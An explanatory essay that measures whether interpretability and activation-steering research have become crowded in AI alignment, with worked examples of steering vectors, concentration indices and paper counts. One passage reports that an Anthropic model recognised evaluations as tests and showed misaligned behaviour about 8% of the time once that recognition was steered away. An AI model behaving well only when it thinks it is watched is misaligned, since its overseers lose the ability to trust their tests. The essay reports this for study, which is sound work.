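# Measuring how crowded interpretability and steering have become in AI alignment research

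## What would it mean for interpretability and steering to be crowded?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to notice when they don't. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Steering, also called activation engineering, changes a model's output by altering its internal activations while it runs, usually by adding a direction vector (a list of numbers) to them. Since at least 2023, some people in the field have complained that too many of their colleagues, especially newcomers, work on interpretability, while others reply that far too few do. They disagree partly about facts, such as how many people do this work, and partly about what counts as crowded.

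### Reading and editing activations

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them, until the last layer predicts the next token. The lists in the middle are called activations. The model's weights are the numbers that training fixed beforehand. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and record every activation. But as Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025, "We just don't know what any of it means."

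"Mechanistic" interpretability aims to identify the computations a model performs. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a user asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model's internal representation of Dallas activates its representation of Texas, which together with "capital" activates its representation of Austin.

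The simplest tool is the linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains with an imaginary model of three neurons. Researchers make the model process cats in various contexts, average the activations and get, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35], which marks a direction in three-dimensional space. When later activations point close to that direction, the model is probably processing something about cats. Probes need so little compute that they can run on every query, and Nanda's team found that they picked out harmful prompts better than more sophisticated methods. But a probe detects only a concept someone thought to look for, and it reveals little about how the model uses that concept.

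Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for concepts that nobody listed in advance. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many of them. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all zeros, from which it can reconstruct the original. Each entry in the list is a feature, which ideally stands for one concept. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. The features proved less precise than they first looked. According to Astral Codex Ten, one that seemed to mean "God" might also fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

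Probes and SAEs read activations; steering writes to them. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, built a steering vector from two one-word prompts, "Love" and "Hate". Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a model has three numbers per token instead of the 1,600 of GPT-2-XL, one of the models they used. The researcher runs "Love" through the model and copies the activations that enter some chosen layer, say [3, 1, 0]. "Hate" gives [−1, 1, 2]. Subtraction leaves the steering vector:

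[3, 1, 0] − [−1, 1, 2] = [4, 0, −2]

The middle number cancels because the two prompts have it in common. What remains is, roughly, the difference between love and hate. Now a user's prompt arrives, with activations [0, 2, 1] at the same layer. The researcher picks a strength, here 0.5, and adds the scaled vector:

[0, 2, 1] + 0.5 × [4, 0, −2] = [2, 2, 0]

The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered numbers. In the real experiment, the unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". The steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team generated three completions for each demonstration and printed the most compelling, so the pair shows only what can happen. A count is better evidence. Adding a "weddings" vector at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding-related words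 from about 2% to more than 90%. The effect on toxicity was much smaller, a fall from 0.114 to 0.108 on the newer Llama 3 model. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, later averaged the difference over pairs of positive and negative examples of a behaviour.

Two honest counts of interpretability papers can differ a good deal, because researchers disagree about what belongs in the field. Steering is one disputed case. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025, sorts research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims at understanding. Mechanistic interpretability does both, while steering uses the internals but often aims only at control, so it falls in a different category. Turner and colleagues see a closer tie, because if adding the love-minus-hate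 direction produces talk of love, that is causal evidence that the model uses the direction. Another disputed case is a system that learns to answer questions about another model's activations. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such a system may be useful without providing a mechanistic explanation.

### Why one graphics card is enough

Turner and colleagues report using a single Nvidia card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with 8 billion weights would fit on that card, since it takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Their method requires only ordinary runs of the model, not training, which would need far more memory. They found most of their prompt pairs in minutes, and the first author got several striking results within an hour of first trying the technique. However, companies that offer a model over the internet generally do not expose its activations, so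 a newcomer needs an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for download.

Open tooling includes open-weight models, free code libraries, pretrained SAEs and browsing interfaces. A free steering library, documented in IBM's *Activation Addition (ActAdd)*, needs only two prompts and a layer number from the user. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a better way to read concepts off a model's middle layers and released the code, precomputed results and a browser demo. Precomputed results matter most when the first step takes a lot of storage and computing power. Nanda's team used 20 petabytes of storage, and about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, to make SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Someone who downloads a finished SAE needs almost none of that storage or computing power.

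Other work in the field needs more resources. Google DeepMind's team thinks most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long written reasoning and agents acting in complex environments.

### Growth, concentration, duplication and crowding

People who call a topic crowded may have any of four things in mind.

Growth means more papers or more people than before. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023), Stephen Casper reported a "massive new surge" of interest in interpretability during 2022 and pointed to a dataset of 5,199 papers on it. This shows growth, but not whether other topics grew just as fast.

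Concentration is how unevenly a field's work is spread over its topics. It depends on topic shares. A topic share is the fraction of a stated total (papers, people, applications or dollars) that belongs to one topic. Economists' standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A high value means that a few topics account for most of the work, which could be good or bad for the field.

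Duplication means finding the same result twice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that another team independently developed a similar steering method, and Amodei writes that Anthropic discovered the use of SAEs "in parallel with others". Duplication can happen even in a tiny field, and some of it is healthy. One of Nanda's papers needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and he told Wiblin that he was still not entirely sure of the third paper.

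A topic is crowded when research is so concentrated on it that one more person would add less value there than elsewhere. Crowding depends on what the next person would add, not on the average contribution of the people already working on the topic.

A hypothetical field of 100 researchers shows how these can differ. In this field, 33 researchers work on interpretability, and we measure the value of one more person's work in arbitrary units per year.

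| | Whole field | On interpretability | Share | One more person there adds | One more person on the best other topic adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 33 | 33% | 5 | 4 |
| After tenfold growth | 1,000 | 330 | 33% | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a third of the field, 33 researchers, works on interpretability. The topic is not yet crowded, because a new researcher would still do more good there than anywhere else. Then every topic grows tenfold. Interpretability now has 330 researchers, but its share of the field is unchanged, so the field is no more concentrated than before. The topic has nevertheless become crowded, because its easy problems were solved faster than those in other topics, and a new researcher would now do more good elsewhere. The 330 may still do excellent work on average. If two of them publish the same finding in the same month, that is duplication, which changes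 neither the headcount nor the share.

### The dispute

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety courses, argued against interpretability research in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). The main hope for interpretability is to catch a model that deceives its overseers, and Segerie judged the tools of the time nowhere near able to do it. Segerie also argued that cataloguing every feature would not help much, because danger lies in high-level abilities such as hacking, and no single feature is good or bad in itself. Segerie thought it far easier to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

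Segerie also gave figures on what newcomers choose. At the end of the June 2023 round of ARENA, a training course in AI safety, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by the organisation Apart Research drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. These figures are evidence of crowding only when combined with the arguments about value. Segerie was less confident about senior researchers.

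Some months earlier Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had commented under scasper's post that it was "plausible that too much effort is going to interp at the margin". Redwood was running a programme that brought people into interpretability at the time. Greenblatt worried more about the quality and direction of the work than about the number of people doing it. One reason for doubt Greenblatt gave in the later dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* was that existing explanations account for too little of what models can do. Another reader replied to the original comment, "What's the counterfactual?" This is the right question because a topic is crowded only in comparison with something else a newcomer could do.

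Amodei argues that interpretability urgently needs more researchers. He expects it to become a reliable way of diagnosing problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore sees a race between the two, and calls for many more academics and independent researchers to join the field, since much of the work doesn't need huge computing resources. Amodei acknowledges a commercial interest, since Anthropic intends to use its interpretability work to help sell products. A larger problem is that he compares the attention interpretability gets with the attention new model releases get. Interpretability could need many more researchers, as he says, and still be crowded relative to the rest of AI safety if the rest has an even greater shortage.

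In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University (2025) defends the field on other grounds. He answers the objection that neural networks are too complex to understand by comparing them to living things, which biologists study despite their complexity. Neural networks ought to be easier to study, he argues, because people designed and built them. He also answers those who see no practical gains by listing some, including better model designs that followed from the discovery of induction heads, a pattern-copying mechanism inside language models. But he concedes that safety gains so far seemed to come mostly from testing behaviour and adjusting training, and that he had no success story for interpretability. He advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". Potts defends interpretability well as a science, but his argument gives only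 a weak reason for another safety researcher to work on it.

A candidate for the missing success story appeared soon afterwards. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. According to Google DeepMind's team, Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, and the model then showed misaligned behaviour roughly 8% of the time. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs, on which the field had spent far more effort, did no better. The DeepMind team had already cut back its own SAE research because the technique did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment, in effect judging that this part of interpretability was crowded. The team found it "pretty hard to tell" whether the older project of fully reverse-engineering models was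 overcrowded.

Nanda's view falls between the camps. He once saw a low chance that mechanistic interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, but by 2025 he saw a high chance that it would be a medium one. He told Wiblin that one should expect the subfield to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" because its puzzles are unusually attractive, its teaching materials are better than those of newer areas, and it takes little computing power to start. He still wanted more talented people in it, because he thinks all of AI safety is badly short of them. He also warned that researchers are less interchangeable between subfields than people assume when they discuss neglected topics, which implies that a topic can be crowded for one newcomer and not for another. He thinks someone with a strong bent for the work should do it, and someone indifferent should probably pick a more neglected area.

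The value of adding one more researcher can also change while the number of researchers stays the same. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved from the long-term goal of fully understanding models towards safety work that would be useful now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason given in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This weakens Segerie's argument that overseers could simply read the chain of thought, and makes tools that inspect activations directly more valuable.

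### The kinds of data

Nobody has a direct measure of what one more researcher would add, so the evidence consists of counts.

- Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, are numerous and carry dates, but most counts of them rely on a keyword proxy, the number of papers that match a search phrase.
- Forum posts capture work that never becomes a paper, mixed in with commentary and argument.
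- Conference and workshop papers have got past reviewers, so their numbers reflect the reviewers' tastes as well as the authors'.
- Applications to research programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors, show what people want to work on before anyone selects among them.
- Headcounts and surveys come closest to measuring effort, provided that someone decides how to count a person who divides the week between two topics.
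- Grant records show what funders paid for, which may be a cause of a surge or a response to one.

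## How is concentration turned into a number?

Measures of concentration start from topic shares. If n of a field's N pieces of work belong to a topic, its share is

s = n / N

For a whole field with k topics, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent. Squaring the shares and adding them gives 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26. The department squares percentages instead of fractions, so its figure is 2,600, and a monopoly has the maximum of 10,000.

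The HHI is also the chance that two papers drawn at random are on the same topic, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. *SciEvo* (2024), which analyses about two million papers, uses the chance that they are on different topics, 1 − HHI, under the name Simpson's diversity index.

Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of topics, which is the number of equal-sized topics that would produce the same HHI. For the four firms, the same calculation gives 1 / 0.26, or about 3.8, which is slightly below four because the firms differ slightly in size.

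Ecologists and information theorists often prefer Shannon entropy, where ln is the natural logarithm:

H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + sₖ ln sₖ)

Entropy is zero when all the work is in one topic, and it rises as work spreads out. An entropy of 2.8 is hard for most people to interpret, so *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), which compares machine-learning journals and conferences, raises e to the power of the entropy to get another effective number of topics. For the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, this number was about 16.

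The two effective numbers can differ widely. Imagine a field in which one topic has half of all papers and fifty others have 1% each. Its HHI is 0.255, almost the same as that of the four firms, so it has about four effective topics by the HHI but 14 by entropy. The fifty small topics make up half of the field, but squaring reduces their combined contribution to the HHI to 0.005. The HHI is therefore more useful to someone worried that one or two topics dominate, and entropy to someone worried that small topics are disappearing. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) used several such metrics on AI preprints and found that the diversity of themes rose as deep learning spread, then stagnated and perhaps began to fall.

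Neither index shows which topic is large. A field could be highly concentrated on a topic nobody in this dispute is complaining about, so any index has to be reported together with interpretability's share.

### 607 outputs, sorted two ways

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a convenient dataset to practise on. The review, the third in an annual series, covers papers and blog posts from December 2024 to November 2025. The team sorted them into "research agendas", such as debate or data filtering, and the agendas into groups.

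The review's website gives a count for every agenda in its three largest groups. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* covers work on a model's internals and has 202 outputs in 14 agendas. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* has 222 outputs in 25 agendas. *Evals* (2025) covers tests of what models can do and tend to do, and has 183 outputs in 12 agendas. The individual agenda counts add up to these three figures, which total 607.

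The shares of the three groups are 0.333, 0.366 and 0.301, so

HHI = 0.1107 + 0.1338 + 0.0909 = 0.335

and the effective number is 3.0. Three groups cannot score below 0.333, so these are about as even as three groups can be.

Sorting the same 607 outputs into 51 agendas instead of groups gives an HHI of 0.035 and an effective number of 29. The Department of Justice generally calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points and moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800. On that scale, the outputs score 3,354 when sorted into groups and 349 when sorted into agendas. The thresholds are not useful here because there is no agreed definition of a single topic in AI safety.

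Most of the agenda-level figure comes from a few large agendas. The largest, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its failures), has 57 outputs, or 9% of the total, but contributes a quarter of the HHI. Sparse coding, which contains most of the work on SAEs, is next with 44. At this level of detail, the most obvious concentration is in red-teaming, not interpretability.

A third grouping, the one critics of interpretability have in mind, merges the 14 white-box agendas into a single topic and leaves the other 37 as they are. The HHI rises to 0.133 and the effective number falls to 7.5. Interpretability now has 33% of the outputs, while the next largest topic, red-teaming, still has 9%. Anyone who sets "interpretability" beside "debate" or "chain-of-thought monitoring" is comparing a whole group with single agendas. That may be reasonable if interpretability researchers share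 tools and can easily move between agendas, but then the same test should apply to evaluations, whose 12 agendas also have much in common.

The review has four smaller groups. *Theory* has 65 outputs in nine agendas. The review's full text lists 62 more on systems of many agents, 25 on getting AI to do the alignment work, and 13 on designs meant to be safe by construction. That brings the total to 772 outputs in 74 agendas. Another 54 outputs are listed under companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The calculation below omits them because a company is not a topic and many of the same papers also appear under an agenda.

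| How the outputs are sorted | Outputs | HHI | Effective number, from HHI | Effective number, from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 largest groups | 607 | 0.335 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Their 51 agendas | 607 | 0.035 | 28.7 | 37.9 |
| All 7 groups | 772 | 0.222 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| All 74 agendas | 772 | 0.024 | 41.8 | 56.1 |

### The total and the unit

The four small groups also lower interpretability's share, from 33% to 26%, just by enlarging the total. Economists face the same problem when they define a market. Snyder (2024), in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, recalls Jeff Bezos telling the US Congress in 2020 that Amazon accounted for less than 1% of a $25 trillion market. Its share of a narrower market would have been much larger. Arb Research leaves out policy, misuse and most general testing of capabilities, so interpretability's share would be below 26% if "AI safety" were defined more broadly.

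The unit of measurement matters at least as much. Arb Research counts outputs and also estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on most agendas. Sparse coding has 44 outputs, compared with 33 for reverse engineering, the agenda of working out a model's algorithms piece by piece. But reverse engineering has more people working on it, with an estimated 100 to 200 FTEs compared with 50 to 100 for sparse coding.

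The gap is wider for what the review calls iterative alignment, the routine work of training a model towards better behaviour. Its pretraining and post-training agendas have 18 outputs in total, fewer than half as many as sparse coding. Yet the review estimates that iterative alignment has more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", at least five times as many as sparse coding. Most of them work on post-training teams at AI companies. Which of the two the field appears to prefer therefore depends on whether papers or people are counted. The FTE figures are rough guesses with wide ranges, but that imprecision is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

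Even "output" is not a consistent unit for counting. The capability evaluations category includes a call for grant applications from the funder Open Philanthropy, and the red-teaming category lists Petri, a tool for auditing models, and the study *Agentic Misalignment* twice each.

Other works appear under several agendas, which Arb Research allows on purpose. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, for example, is in one white-box agenda and two black-box ones, so it adds one output to the first group and two to the second. *SciEvo* instead splits each item in its own data equally among its fields. By that rule, *Persona Features* would add a third of an output to white-box safety and two thirds to black-box safety. All the figures above count listings, not distinct works. Correcting them would require matching every title in the review and would probably move the group shares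 by a few points at most.

### Where does steering belong?

A small topic's share can depend more on how the categories are drawn than on anything else. The review puts its activation engineering agenda, with 15 outputs, under white-box safety. It puts two more steering agendas under black-box safety, "Inference-time: Steering" with 4 outputs and "Character training and persona steering" with 13. Steering makes up 2.5% of the 607 outputs if only activation engineering is counted, and 5.3% if all three agendas are. The shares fall to 1.9% and 4.1% if the total is all 772 outputs.

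The larger count is too high because much of the work in it does not alter a model's activations. Of the four outputs on the review's *Inference-time* (2025) page, one does arithmetic on a model's weights, which the agenda's own description rules out. Another is a benchmark for reward models, which score answers during training. A third defends against jailbreaks by evaluating prompts. Only the fourth, *In-Distribution Steering*, looks like steering in the strict sense. The benchmark may be there because some academics use "steerability" as an alternative term for alignment, and Arb Research used it as a search term.

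The persona agenda is even looser. It includes essays on what kind of character a chatbot has, a document describing the intended character of one of Anthropic's models, and several papers on training. Its clearest case of steering, *Persona Vectors*, also appears under activation engineering, so adding the two agendas counts the paper twice.

Some steering work is listed elsewhere. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* is under sparse coding, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* is under an agenda on monitoring concepts. A stricter count, based on titles alone, would keep the 15 and add *In-Distribution Steering* and these two, for a total of 18 outputs, or 3% of the 607. A few more may have titles that don't make the topic clear, but nothing in this list suggests that steering alone makes up a large part of the field.

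### How a curated list distorts the shares

According to the review's *Methodology* page, Arb Research collected every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. It added every post on the Alignment Forum and every post about AI on the related site LessWrong, along with links from published reading lists, Twitter, conferences and workshops. This produced about 3,300 candidates.

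A language model then removed irrelevant links and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. The model systematically left things out, so the team kept the filter cautious, then reviewed and reclassified the remaining links by hand. Between 700 and 800 links remained; Arb Research's own figures differ. The team divided about 70 agendas among its members, who spent only about two hours on each entry. The team also asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

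A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work the review covers, pointed out that the review listed three papers under titles that did not exist, although the links led to real work. Arb Research has since corrected them. An invented title for a real paper doesn't change a count, but the commenter wondered how many other sections had the same problem.

Selection is a more serious problem when measuring concentration. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, 700 on one topic and 100 on each of three others. Its HHI is 0.52 and its effective number of topics is 1.9. A curator who wants to show readers the full range of work picks the best 20 papers on each topic. The resulting list of 80 papers has an HHI of 0.25 and an effective number of 4, so it serves those readers well but shows almost none of the field's concentration.

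Arb Research did not sample that evenly, since its agendas range from 2 outputs to 57. But it wanted to help new researchers see their options and spent roughly equal time on each entry. Both tend to even out the counts, because two hours is enough to find most of the papers on a tiny agenda but not on a huge one. The field is therefore probably more concentrated than the table suggests.

It is harder to say whether interpretability's own share is too low. None of the three search phrases mentions interpretability, so an academic paper on SAEs that never uses the words "AI safety" or "AI alignment" would enter the list only if it happened to be found through its author or a reading list. The same is true of the many academic papers on jailbreaks or unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model). Arb Research adds that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work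 that already fits into a paper. That favours any topic with established methods and quick experiments, including interpretability.

Keyword counts of preprints and classifications of whole conferences include every paper that meets a fixed rule, so they avoid the curator's bias, but they have other problems.

### Has the topic outgrown the field?

A share at one date cannot show a surge. For that one needs relative growth, the topic's growth divided by the field's. If the topic goes from n₀ to n₁ papers while the field goes from N₀ to N₁, then

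relative growth = (n₁ / n₀) ÷ (N₁ / N₀)

Suppose a topic grows from 20 papers to 60 while its field grows from 200 to 400. The topic has tripled and the field has doubled, so relative growth is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. This equals the topic's new share of the field divided by its old share, here 15% ÷ 10%. A value of 1 means that the topic has kept pace with the field, however fast it grew. Very small topics can give extreme values, since a topic that goes from two papers to ten has grown fivefold by adding only eight papers.

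Both counts have to come from the same source, gathered in the same way, because a more thorough search can raise a count even if the field hasn't grown. The *Shallow Review* had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimates that the field itself grows by around 20% a year, and explains the larger increase in links by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown."

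For example, an agenda whose listings rose from 30 to 80 between the last two editions grew 2.7-fold, as fast as the whole list, so its relative growth is 1. Dividing 2.7 by the field's estimated growth of 1.2 instead would give 2.2, which would look like a surge but would be due entirely to the extra searching.

Comparing shares within each edition would remove most of this problem, but the categories changed between editions. The main division went from "control" versus "understanding" in 2024 to black-box versus white-box work in 2025, and character training and representation geometry became sections of their own. The headings therefore give no reliable growth rate for interpretability or steering. To calculate one, someone would have to re-sort the older links under the newer headings.

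### Counting repeated work

None of these figures registers duplication: the 44 outputs on sparse coding could contain 44 findings or the same finding 44 times.

The usual approach is to compare texts. A language model converts each paper, or its abstract, into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares the directions of two lists. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) uses embeddings of 768 numbers, finds the 50 nearest neighbours of each paper, and averages the distance to them:

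neighbour distance = average over the 50 nearest papers of (1 − cosine similarity)

A low neighbour distance means that many others have written something close to this paper. The study calls this "epistemic crowding", but it differs from crowding as defined earlier because it doesn't measure what the next researcher would add. Neighbour distance also depends on the size of the topic. If a topic doubles its output while covering the same range of ideas, neighbour distance will fall even if nobody has repeated anyone. A fair comparison between a large topic and a small one would use random samples of equal size from each.

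*The Vendi Score* (2022) takes an approach closer to the effective number of topics. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of papers, where each paper has a similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing the table by the number of papers and calculating its eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how much independent variation a table contains) gives a set of values λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ that add up to 1. These take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

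Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

For two papers with similarity 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.4, meaning the pair is as diverse as 1.4 completely different papers. Two identical papers would score 1, and two with nothing in common would score 2.

If papers on the same topic all had similarity 1 and papers on different topics had similarity 0, the eigenvalues would be the topic shares, and the Vendi score would exactly equal the effective number from entropy. The score doesn't require sorting papers into categories, but it depends on the model used to measure similarity. It is also slow to compute for large collections. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the computation grows with the cube of the number of items. The review's 772 outputs would be easy to score, but 100,000 preprints would take about two million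 times as much computation.

Comparing whole papers can miss an argument repeated in an otherwise new paper. *More of the same?* (2026) looks for matching passages, and measures how much of a paper's text has a match and how many papers have at least one. Across eight searches in different scientific fields, it found more similarity in 2021–2025 than in 2015–2020. The study compared papers with earlier work on the same topic and on unrelated topics, and adjusted separately for changes in the length and type of papers. It also ruled out the possibility that passages in general had moved closer together in the embedding space. The same checks would be useful in any study of interpretability papers.

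All of these methods measure similar wording, which is only a rough guide to repeated results. Under activation engineering, the *Shallow Review* includes two posts by Jacob Dunefsky about steering vectors made from a single example. A similarity measure would probably rate them as near-duplicates, but one is about whether such vectors generalise and the other reports that they can cause broad misbehaviour. These measures can just as easily miss real duplicates, because two teams that find the same effect independently may name it differently, test it on different models and describe it in different terms. Finding those duplicates requires reading the papers.

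## What do arXiv and forum counts show?

Two people who run the same keyword search on the same day get the same count. But a search matches words, and researchers often describe the same work in different words.

Paper counts usually come from searches of arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers post their preprints. A history of AI safety posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 uses arXiv searches to count papers in 23 research directions. It gives yearly figures for interpretability and for AI safety as a whole, so we can check whether interpretability has grown faster than the field.

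### From a phrase to a count

A single search phrase will miss work that goes by another name, so the LessWrong history joins several phrases with OR, and a paper needs to match only one. Its interpretability query covers mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing.

The history searches titles and abstracts for these phrases. Searching the full text would find more papers, including many that only cite other work on sparse autoencoders.

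Authors file each preprint under subject categories such as cs.LG for machine learning or cs.CR for security, and the history also limits its query for each direction to a different set of these categories. Its query on adversarial attacks includes security and computer vision, for example, while the one on governance includes "computers and society". This keeps out papers from distant fields that happen to share a phrase. It also means that the counts for two directions come from different pools of papers, which may explain part of any gap between them.

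A paper can have several dates, because authors revise preprints and a conference may publish the same work a year later. The history uses the date of submission to arXiv. Its data for 2026 cover only the first half of the year, so they would look like a collapse if plotted beside full years.

A paper about probing sparse autoencoders matches two search phrases, so a researcher who searches for each separately and adds the results will count it twice. A combined query returns it once. The history's figure for the whole field, labelled a deduplicated safety corpus, comes from one combined query of safety-specific phrases. But its counts for the 23 separate directions overlap, because activation steering is part of interpretability and the broad "alignment" direction covers nearly everything. Adding those counts does not give a meaningful total.

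The last step is to check the results by hand. Precision is the fraction of matching papers that are really on the topic. Recall is the fraction of all papers on the topic that the search finds. Together they correct the raw count:

estimated papers = matches × precision / recall

Suppose a search returns 600 papers, and someone reads a random sample of 100 and finds that 80 are on the topic. Precision is 0.8, so about 480 of the 600 are relevant. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a list of relevant papers from another source, such as the publication pages of a few research groups. If the search finds 30 of the 50 papers on that list, recall is 0.6 and the estimated total is 480 / 0.6 = 800 relevant papers. With only 50 papers on the list, the true recall could easily be anywhere between 0.46 and 0.74, which puts the total between about 650 and 1,040.

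The LessWrong history rates the noise in each query as low, medium or high, which is much coarser than a measured precision. False matches are also easier to notice than missing papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted companies' papers into research areas with help from the language model GPT-4o. A commenter who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work checked the study's data files and found about half of that work missing and two other papers wrongly labelled as interpretability. The researchers replied that they had reviewed GPT-4o's labels and put both papers in other categories, but such a review could not catch papers missing from the files. In September 2024 they issued a corrected version of the study because problems with their code had excluded some relevant papers.

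Imperfect precision and recall distort growth rates less than totals, because they cancel out if they stay the same from year to year. For a young topic, they probably don't stay the same. If recall rises from 0.3 to 0.6 because researchers have adopted a new phrase, the count doubles without any extra research. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, is an extreme case. The LessWrong history dates its beginning to 2013, but the arXiv count includes very few papers on it before 2024, because the name came into use long after the work began.

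The person counting can also change the query. The history's author kept widening the searches while collecting the data, and warns that this caused much of the apparent jump in the separate directions. The author then rebuilt all 23 series with one method, so the figures below at least use the same query in every year.

### Interpretability against the whole field

The ratio in this table is the number of papers matching the interpretability query divided by the number in the safety corpus. The overlap between the two searches explains the last column, but the history does not include that overlap.

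| Year | Interpretability query | Safety corpus | Ratio | Share of papers found by either search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 19.7% | 16.4–19.7% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19.0% | 15.9–19.0% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14.0% | 12.3–14.0% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 11.7% | 10.5–11.7% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17.2% | 14.7–17.2% |

The number of interpretability papers rose about 9.5-fold in four years, while the safety corpus grew about 10.9-fold. Interpretability therefore grew slightly less than the corpus, with a relative growth of 9.5 / 10.9, or just under 0.9.

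From 2021 to 2024, interpretability grew 3.7-fold and the corpus 6.2-fold, so the ratio of interpretability to the corpus fell by two fifths. In 2025, interpretability grew 2.6-fold and the corpus only 1.7-fold, so the ratio rose by about half. The ratio therefore shows a surge when measured from 2024 but a slight decline when measured from 2021. The complaint that interpretability is taking over the field fits only the last year of the data.

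The two series come from separate searches, so the ratio is not a true topic share. A paper on sparse autoencoders that never mentions safety will match the interpretability query but may not be in the safety corpus. The same problem affects the history's count for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and related methods, which rose from 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dividing the 2025 count by the safety corpus gives 47%, but many of the people writing those papers were presumably not thinking about safety, because RLHF had become a standard way of training commercial chatbots.

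The same could be true of interpretability to a lesser degree. The overlap between the two searches is unknown, but it makes little difference to interpretability's share. If none of the 657 interpretability papers from 2025 were in the safety corpus, the two searches together would have found 3,813 + 657 = 4,470 different papers, and interpretability would make up 14.7% of them. If all 657 were in the corpus, the share would be 17.2%. The true share is between these two figures, and the last column of the table repeats the calculation for each year.

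The highest possible share for 2024 is well below the lowest possible share for either 2021 or 2025, so the dip does not depend on the overlap. The ranges for 2021 and 2025 intersect, so we cannot tell from these data whether interpretability had a larger share at the end of the period than at the start. The calculation also does not account for papers in the safety corpus that are about interpretability but match none of the query's phrases, which would raise the share.

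A change in labels may explain part of the dip. The safety corpus grew 2.5-fold in 2024, while Arb Research puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, so the two figures probably measure different things. Many academics already working on robustness or bias may have begun to put "AI safety" in their abstracts, which would enlarge the corpus faster than the community Arb Research follows. Interpretability's share would then fall even if no researchers stopped working on it.

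Arb Research's list also gives interpretability a larger share, between a quarter and a third of outputs depending on which total is used. Its white-box heading covers steering and several kinds of monitoring that the three search phrases can miss, and the list includes forum posts. The two figures differ by up to a factor of two, and there is no reason to treat either as the correct one.

### One word too many

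An earlier version of the history's query included the bare word "interpretability". Removing it cut the count severalfold, because the word had matched papers from all over machine learning. For example, a paper about predicting hospital readmissions is irrelevant to the dispute over crowding, but it may contain the phrase "accuracy and interpretability", meaning that doctors can read the resulting rules.

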